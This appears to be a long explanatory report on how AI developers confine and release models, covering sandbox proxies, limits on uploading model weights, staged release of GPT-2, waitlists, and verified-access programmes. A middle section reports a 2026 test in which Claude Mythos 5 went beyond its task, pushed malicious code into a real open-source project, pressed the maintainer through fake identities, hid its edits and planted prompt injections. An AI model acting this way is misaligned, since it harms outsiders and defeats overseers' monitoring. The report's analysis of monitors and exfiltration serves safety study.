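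Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, at first relied heavily on asking the user to approve its commands. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox that limited which files and sites the agent could reach. Anthropic reported that this had cut approval requests by 84% in internal use. A version that ran on Anthropic's computers could reach only permitted sites by default, though users could choose no access or full access.

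A list of permitted sites usually works as follows:

1. The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet. Its only way out leads to a proxy, a separate program that passes requests on.
2. When the agent wants a package, it sends the proxy a request that includes the name of the site.
3. The proxy looks for that name on the list. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the request or asks the user.
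4. If the name is there, the proxy may also check the type of request. A strict setting lets the agent fetch material but not post any.
5. The proxy forwards the request and passes the reply back into the sandbox.

The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change the list. A hostile web page might persuade the agent to send passwords to a stranger's site, but it can't persuade the proxy, which only compares the site's name with the list. This is the kind of "dumb" precaution the 2012 oracle paper recommended, and it does the job Lampson gave to the supervisor in 1973.

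The weakness of a list of permitted sites is that it approves whole sites, regardless of what people post there. Programmers store and share code on GitHub, so a coding agent is much less useful without it, but anyone can publish there. A page on a permitted site can therefore contain hostile instructions, and an agent with permission to post can publish private information. Lampson's rules would require the same confinement for every untrusted program the agent calls, but nobody can impose that on a public website. A shorter list is safer but interrupts more work, and Babcock and colleagues had warned that researchers would break safeguards that annoyed them. Annoyed customers of Codex and Claude Code could choose full access in the settings.

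### Slowing the weights down

A company that sells access to a model can't take the computers that run it offline, because the answers have to reach customers. But it can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the model's weights.

Anthropic described a limit on outgoing data in May 2025, when it applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The weights are so large that copying them out would involve an unusual amount of outgoing data, which security systems can block. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. This is close to Turchin's rule that nobody should be able to release an AI alone.

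A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would make a two-terabyte file. Over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy it in under half an hour, probably before anyone had investigated the alarm. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about six months. A thief who accepted a somewhat worse model could compress the file to a quarter of its size, but copying it would still take about six weeks.

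The same limit works against an escaping model, because a model can't run on somebody else's computers until its weights have been copied there. The developer doesn't have to work out whether suspicious traffic comes from a spy, an employee or the model itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this case in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), which argues that weights are unusually practical to protect this way because they are so much larger than the text a model sends out.

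That comparison is less favourable for a very popular service. A billion answers a day, at 2,000 characters each, also come to about two terabytes. A single cap on all outgoing data would have to be at least that high, and a thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of the traffic would have the whole file in 100 days. The developer therefore needs separate, much lower limits on everything except answers, and some way of checking that the answers contain no hidden data. This is Lampson's old compromise of limiting how much data a covert channel can carry without trying to close it.

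Anthropic called its controls preliminary. It expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. In June 2024, OpenAI had published an outline of its own measures for protecting weights, partly to help other laboratories. It also expected its measures to change.

Limiting speed doesn't protect small secrets such as passwords, which are only a few bytes. It also doesn't prevent a model from causing harm elsewhere without moving its weights. In July 2026, a model tried to harm people outside a test in this way.

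### Tests that reached real people

Safety testers have good reason to cut off the network, because they often disable a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. But some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests with a live network connection.

In some cases the testers didn't know about the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic didn't find one of the incidents, from January 2026, until August, when it turned up among transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of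 internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further incidents as serious. Checking from inside a sandbox, before a test, whether it can reach the internet takes far less work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the two cases, noting that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left the internet connection on deliberately. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent practises attacks, and the agent had to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that the agents needed to download tools and that a human attacker would have the internet too. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

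AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, about one in five of the 43 it took part in.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. This is called a supply-chain attack, because the code would reach everyone who used the project's software. The model submitted the code as a proposed improvement and created fake identities to press the maintainer, the volunteer in charge, to accept it. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also wrote its own prompt injection, in the form of hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. A human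 reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the alert came from its general security systems.

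One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Lampson's starting condition was that a confined program must keep no memory from one run to the next. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but they could still use the public internet as a shared memory.

UK AISI stresses that the agents used a connection it had given them, and that none of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Babcock and colleagues say a container should keep an AI off other computers, and the setup failed that standard because AISI hadn't included that restriction. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

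Flaws in the tests were partly responsible. Some instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required, which made the task look impossible. In seven of ten runs with this mistake, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

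### Did the model know they were real?

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model had made a reasonable mistake, clearer information might have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation for AISI by replaying the incident with simulated websites and no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

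An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, and in separate copies asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

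After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. An operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

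Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models used, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Their explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, which may not show what drove its behaviour.

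The finding matters for containment because developers increasingly use AI monitors to read that reasoning. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. A proxy that blocks posting to outside sites does so regardless of the model's reasons.

### Better behaved, or better at spotting tests

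The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had already failed several times at a hacking task and might turn to an outsider's software. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and looked at the reasons models gave for stopping short of that.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
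| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it identified obstacles. A more capable version might face fewer of them. When a model holds back because the target is hard to reach, rather than because it is well behaved, there is a strong argument for making the target harder to reach.

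Anthropic's newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they realised they were being tested. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs it stated that its results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of its task.

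Scenarios like these measure how often a model uses an opening that the testers left. They don't measure whether the model could break out of a well-built sandbox or how much damage it would do outside. A low score might mean that the model respected the limits of its task, saw no practical way to reach the target, or suspected a trap. Even Opus 5's rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 attempted attacks if a company ran 100,000 tasks of this kind.

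### Going offline again

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI now expects staff to justify each connection.

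A list of permitted sites alone might not have prevented the July incident, since GitHub is an obvious site to include for agents that need to download tools. A rule against posting would have made the worst of it much harder. AISI already used finer network controls like these in its other tests, but had exempted the cyber ranges because it wanted them to be realistic.

Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives similar advice to anyone testing the hacking abilities of AI. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to give agents few permissions and credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

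OpenAI has also disconnected training from the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models, which may not yet have finished their safety training. The company used its strongest models to attack the environments' boundaries and look for gaps. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the change followed a series of incidents. The WebGPT paper had argued that web access should carry a burden of proof during training too, and OpenAI evidently no longer thought it could meet that burden for its frontier models.

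Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models use a stored version of the web instead of the live internet, which is almost exactly what Turchin suggested. A model can still practise searching and reading, but if it tries to edit a wiki or write to a stranger, the edit or message won't reach anyone outside. Like Turchin's copy, the stored version doesn't stop the model from learning about people.

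The isolation also ends when OpenAI releases a model, because customers want agents that work on live websites. A model that has practised only on stored pages may then interact for the first time with people who respond to it.

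## Access by application, waitlist and staged release

The early advice was to limit who could use a powerful AI, as well as to limit what it could reach by keeping it off the internet. OpenAI first restricted access to a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Less than four years later, the company made a far more capable model available on a public web page, free to anyone who signed up.

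### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam. OpenAI therefore published only a small version of the model and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

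The company acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model. It expected that withholding its own copy would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss such systems. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May it adopted a method it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions and watching what people did with each:

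- **February 2019:** 124 million weights
- **May 2019:** 355 million
- **August 2019:** 774 million
- **November 2019:** 1.5 billion, the full model

OpenAI also shared the larger versions of GPT-2 early with research partners, including groups at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. The partners worked under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface, or both. They were the closest GPT-2 came to having a small group of trusted users, and OpenAI chose them itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, suggests having a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Testers who rely on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

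### Nine months of looking for misuse

OpenAI described what it had learned in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report that it updated in November. The researchers monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and consulted security experts and defence officials. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but hardly anyone who seemed able to do it. They attributed the talk to the press coverage in February, and it had died down by mid-May. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

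This is decent evidence about amateurs, but much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who don't usually plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Most people also had no access to the full version during those nine months, so nobody could observe what they would do with it.

The partners' results were more worrying. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of news stories GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final gain as a reason to release the full model. That is reasonable for a single step, but a developer who compares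 each model only with the previous one could justify a long series of releases that add up to a large change.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. If it were wrong equally often about human writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written texts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

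By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model partly to show that it was possible. Withholding the weights had delayed wide access by some months but could not have delayed it much longer. OpenAI said it completed the last stage largely to give other developers an example of the whole process.

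### The researchers who wanted the model

Many academic language researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that a few journalists had used the full model before independent researchers could examine it. OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF replied that nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news, so secrecy had no natural end date. It wanted academics to have the full model, and warned that if other companies copied OpenAI, open research could give way to an arms race between corporations.

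Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that publicity is a better defence than secrecy against deceptive technologies, as distinct from destructive ones. People who know about Photoshop are suspicious of odd photographs, whereas knowing that nuclear weapons exist doesn't protect anyone from fallout. The Cornell research gives some reason to doubt his argument. Readers who noticed mistakes in GPT-2's stories often explained them away and rated the stories as credible because they sounded plausible. General awareness also does little against spam, which can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it.

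In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 in a month would cost around $50,000 in rented processors, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. GPT-2 was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which had needed eight graphics processors for a month, so he calculated that the copy would take about 80. He concluded that this cost would stop small organisations but not a foreign government planning to interfere in an election. It would therefore exclude many people who might help to build defences without stopping those most likely to do serious harm. But he also thought that releasing such a tool without warning would leave no time to prepare, and he did not claim to know which choice was right.

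OpenAI later addressed some of these complaints. It gave a few academics the full model through partnerships, and everyone else could get a rough timetable from its staged releases. The central disagreement remained, because the critics thought defenders needed the model at least as much as attackers did.

### Applying to use GPT-3

GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, arrived in 2020. OpenAI did not publish the weights. In June it opened a private beta of an API, which let developers it approved use the model while it stayed on OpenAI's computers.

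OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The largest models were so expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights anyway. The company could also withdraw API access from someone who misused it, but could never take back published weights. This is the main advantage over GPT-2's staged release, in which every step was permanent.

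A developer who wanted to build a product went through several checks:

1. The developer requested access, said what it was for and waited for an invitation.
2. Once inside, the developer could experiment and build an application.
3. Before the application went live, OpenAI reviewed it. Reviewers asked who would use it, how it might go wrong and how open-ended it was.
4. After launch, OpenAI monitored use and could cut off access for harassment, spam, deception and similar abuses.

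OpenAI considered how open-ended an application was, because one that let anyone generate large amounts of text about anything was especially easy to misuse. A tool that only summarised medical appointments, for example, would have been much easier to approve. OpenAI also favoured applications that kept a person involved, filtered the output or limited its length.

The private beta started with a small group but grew quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using the API, and that more than 300 applications were producing 4.5 billion words a day. People could use those applications without applying to OpenAI, so the company was vetting developers more than end users.

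On 18 November 2021, after 17 months, OpenAI dropped the waitlist for developers in the countries it supported. It credited progress on safety, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and its ability to monitor for misuse. It still reviewed developers' apps before they went live. It also banned whole categories of content, including adult material and attempts to influence politics. Its systems could not reliably distinguish harmful adult material from acceptable adult material.

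Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gave a fuller account. The company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also had to deal with misuse such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. In a later trial, these limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI began to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the bigger risk.

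These are useful lessons, and OpenAI probably could not have learned them in a laboratory. They are weaker evidence that the waitlist had become unnecessary. OpenAI had a commercial interest in admitting more customers, and it published no figures on how much misuse its monitoring missed, so a count of hundreds caught could mean that abuse was rare or that detection was poor.

### DALL-E 2's queue

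DALL-E 2, OpenAI's tool for turning written descriptions into pictures, went through similar stages in under six months. According to a timeline OpenAI published in 2022, access began in April with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May the company began admitting up to 1,000 people a week. In July it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people over the following weeks.

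OpenAI ended the waitlist for DALL·E on 28 September 2022. By then, more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that the system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations. That is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images. These figures were a poor guide to how a million strangers would behave, because OpenAI had chosen the first users from people it trusted and had asked them not to share realistic faces.

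OpenAI partly recognised this. When it opened the beta in July, it no longer relied on asking users to follow the rules. The system now rejected uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and OpenAI had improved its filters for violent and sexual images. Starting with a small, well-behaved group had given the company time to build controls for less trustworthy users, which is probably the best use of a waitlist.

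Competition may have led OpenAI to end the DALL-E 2 waitlist sooner. Stability AI had also planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Anyone refused access to DALL-E 2 could soon run a competing model at home. OpenAI gave only safety reasons for ending the waitlist, but by September it protected the public from much less than it had in April.

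### ChatGPT without a queue

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview". It did not require an application, review users' purposes or limit how many people it admitted. OpenAI wanted feedback on the model's weaknesses. It relied on training and an automatic filter to block some kinds of unsafe content, but warned that both would sometimes fail.

Willison (2023) quotes an account in which OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

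The model behind ChatGPT was a modest step. OpenAI had built it from one that finished training in early 2022, and developers could already use similar models through the API. The bigger change was that ChatGPT would answer almost any request from almost anyone. In 2020, OpenAI had described this kind of open-ended application as especially risky.

When ChatGPT launched, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind had decided against releasing its own chatbot, Sparrow, over safety concerns, and that Google was making LaMDA available only in a test environment. Within a few months, Microsoft, Google and Baidu had all released chatbots to the public. Developers still used waitlists for some new features, such as ChatGPT's plugins, but people now expected to be able to use a new chatbot as soon as they signed up.

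ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to figures Altman gave on stage (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion a week, or about one for every seven people on Earth. If only one user in 100,000 wanted to do serious harm, that would be 12,000 people every week. No team could interview every user in advance, so OpenAI has to rely mostly on automatic filters and on banning people after it catches them.

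Keeping a model's weights private still helps its developer control who uses it. In a 2024 submission to the US government, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who had been using OpenAI's models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI might never have noticed them.

### What the reviewers did not look for

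The people who designed oracle AIs also wanted few people to question the machine, mainly because it might manipulate them. OpenAI's reviewers instead asked what a developer would do with GPT-3. They had no reason to check whether GPT-3 could manipulate the developer, since it had trouble staying on topic. Even the Cornell study was about people using a model to deceive other people.

This was sensible for the models of the time, but it means the end of the waitlists settled little about the older worry, which was whether the public could safely talk to a persuasive AI. OpenAI opened its systems because it thought it could catch people who misused them. It offered no evidence that talking to a persuasive AI was safe, and hardly anyone was asking for such evidence when ChatGPT opened.

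Public access also gave developers feedback from a huge number of people on which answers they liked. A sealed machine would not have provided this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had unintentionally made the model flatter its users. OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and that this had probably weakened the controls on flattery. The episode resembles Tegmark's and Russell's example of social media.

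### Learning while the stakes are low

OpenAI releases its models widely because both it and the public need practice with them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one because people can try each system, governments can write rules, and everyone can work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". If developers kept their models secret until one was transformative, the public would have no experience to prepare them for it.

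The GPT-3 record supports part of this argument, since OpenAI had guarded against the wrong kinds of misuse until it saw real ones. The argument also depends on how AI progresses. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a 2025 statement of OpenAI's view. If AI jumped suddenly from toys to world-changing systems, OpenAI wrote, developers would have to prepare for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

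Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 documents favour his account. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and used what it learned from the smaller versions to decide about the larger ones, which is very close to the method it was recommending in 2025.

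The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejects the argument for staged release when it is applied to the most dangerous systems. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* contends that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. This objection doesn't apply to releasing something like GPT-2, but developers can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone, so staged release has to stop before systems become that dangerous.

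The other reply is that public releases encourage developers to race. Howard observed in 2019 that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it can be done. A popular product shows every competitor and investor at once that it can be done and how much money there is to make. If rivals respond by building the next model sooner, society gets more practice with the current system but less time before the next. OpenAI had worried in its founding charter about a race that left no time for safety precautions. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 lessons, left the company and called the race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble".

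Events after ChatGPT's launch fit this reply fairly well, because companies that had been holding chatbots back released them within months. It is harder to say how much sooner this happened because of the launch. The technology was already spreading, as the copies of GPT-2 had shown, and another company might have opened a chatbot to the public in 2023. Secrecy could also have led to a race, as EFF warned, and the public would have known less about it.

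Gradual release would work best if a developer could wait for society to adapt before each new release, but no company controls when its rivals release their systems. By 2026, OpenAI was calling for an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work and society's defences could keep up.

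## Access for verified users

AI companies can't interview a billion users, but they have brought back user checks for their models' riskier abilities. Under trusted access, a developer limits a model or ability to people whose identity or purpose it has checked. Everyone else can still use the ordinary product, which refuses more requests.

### Proving who you are

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its most advanced models through the API. Verification required a government ID from a country OpenAI supports. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

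By late 2026 a customer might face a business check, an individual identity check, or both. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that a business gives its legal name, address and registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. An individual photographs an original ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and no employee can overrule a failed result.

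The limit of one organisation per person makes bans more effective. Without it, someone whom OpenAI had caught sending spam could open a new account within minutes, rather than needing another person's passport. But an ID doesn't show what its owner plans to do, so a criminal with a clean record and a valid passport would pass.

Some developers objected on privacy grounds. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on the company's developer forum, warns that biometric data could be auctioned if a partner company went bankrupt, or stolen by hackers. Another forum post, *FAQ*, complains that unverified customers couldn't receive GPT-5's answers piece by piece as the model wrote them. It's hard to see what danger that restriction prevents, so OpenAI probably had reasons besides safety for requiring verification.

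### Proving what you do

For requests related to hacking, OpenAI wanted to know a user's purpose as well as their name. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from a thief who has stolen it. If a model treats both users the same way, it either blocks the programmer or helps the thief. Information about who is asking can sometimes settle whether the model should help.

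The programme opened on 5 February 2026 as a pilot. In April OpenAI extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse security work less often. In August it reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removed the automatic filters around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red added models that OpenAI had trained specially for hacking.

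OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out what an organisation goes through:

1. **Application.** The organisation fills in a form.
2. **Business check.** Persona, an outside company, verifies the business.
3. **OpenAI's review.** OpenAI decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, and for which tier. Its newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval.
4. **Activation.** Approval changes nothing by itself. An administrator turns the access on for particular staff or projects.
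5. **Use.** Staff may test only systems that the organisation owns or has permission to test.

Approved customers may not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers. Auto-GPT had shown in 2023 that, without such a rule, anyone who paid for the API could pass a model's abilities on to strangers.

Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an ID check and, since autumn 2026, log in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a credential that nobody can copy to another machine. Without the key, a criminal who couldn't pass the checks might steal the account of someone who had. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT with ordinary access.

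Automated classifiers continue to monitor for suspicious activity after users are approved, and some requests stay blocked even in Daybreak Red. OpenAI has also warned that it may limit access for customers whose data it can't keep, because it can't investigate their activity without that data.

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. In August OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Sol itself had learned to refuse these requests, so the filters were evidently not the main obstacle. The test provides little evidence about simpler work, such as reviewing code or checking a patch, for which OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue.

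### The biology version

OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology, but only for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. Their research must also fit their institution's mission, so a vaccine laboratory could presumably justify a question about viruses more easily than a property company could.

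In the contract, the approved institution also confirms that it has a way for staff to report misconduct, controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. Turchin's rules for the staff of an AI laboratory had a similar purpose, but here the institution enforces the safeguards on OpenAI's behalf, and OpenAI has to take its word for much of this.

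This access covers OpenAI's general models. GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised model, has its own vetting. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes offering it to governments and to developers working on defences against biological threats.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It was a general-purpose model, but it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April the company launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

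Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview so that defenders would have a head start. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and some of them might be less careful. In the meantime, the partners could find and fix software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

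Willison, who has often written about the dangers of connected agents, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The restriction was closer to the old advice to allow only a few trusted users than anything since the early partnerships for GPT-2. Anthropic could cite specific flaws to justify it, whereas OpenAI had acted mostly on fears in 2019.

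On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. It couldn't yet open the model to everyone because its safeguards weren't strong and precise enough, and it knew of no other developer whose safeguards were.

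About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos for the public. It limited a stronger model, Mythos 5, to a restricted group. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable's filters might block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

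### The order of 12 June

Both models were available for only a few days. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government used its export control powers, which normally govern what goods and technology may go abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

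Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to be sure of complying. Presumably it had no quick way to tell which customers were American, since most had never given it proof of nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and said companies would need to consider whether to check their users' nationality.

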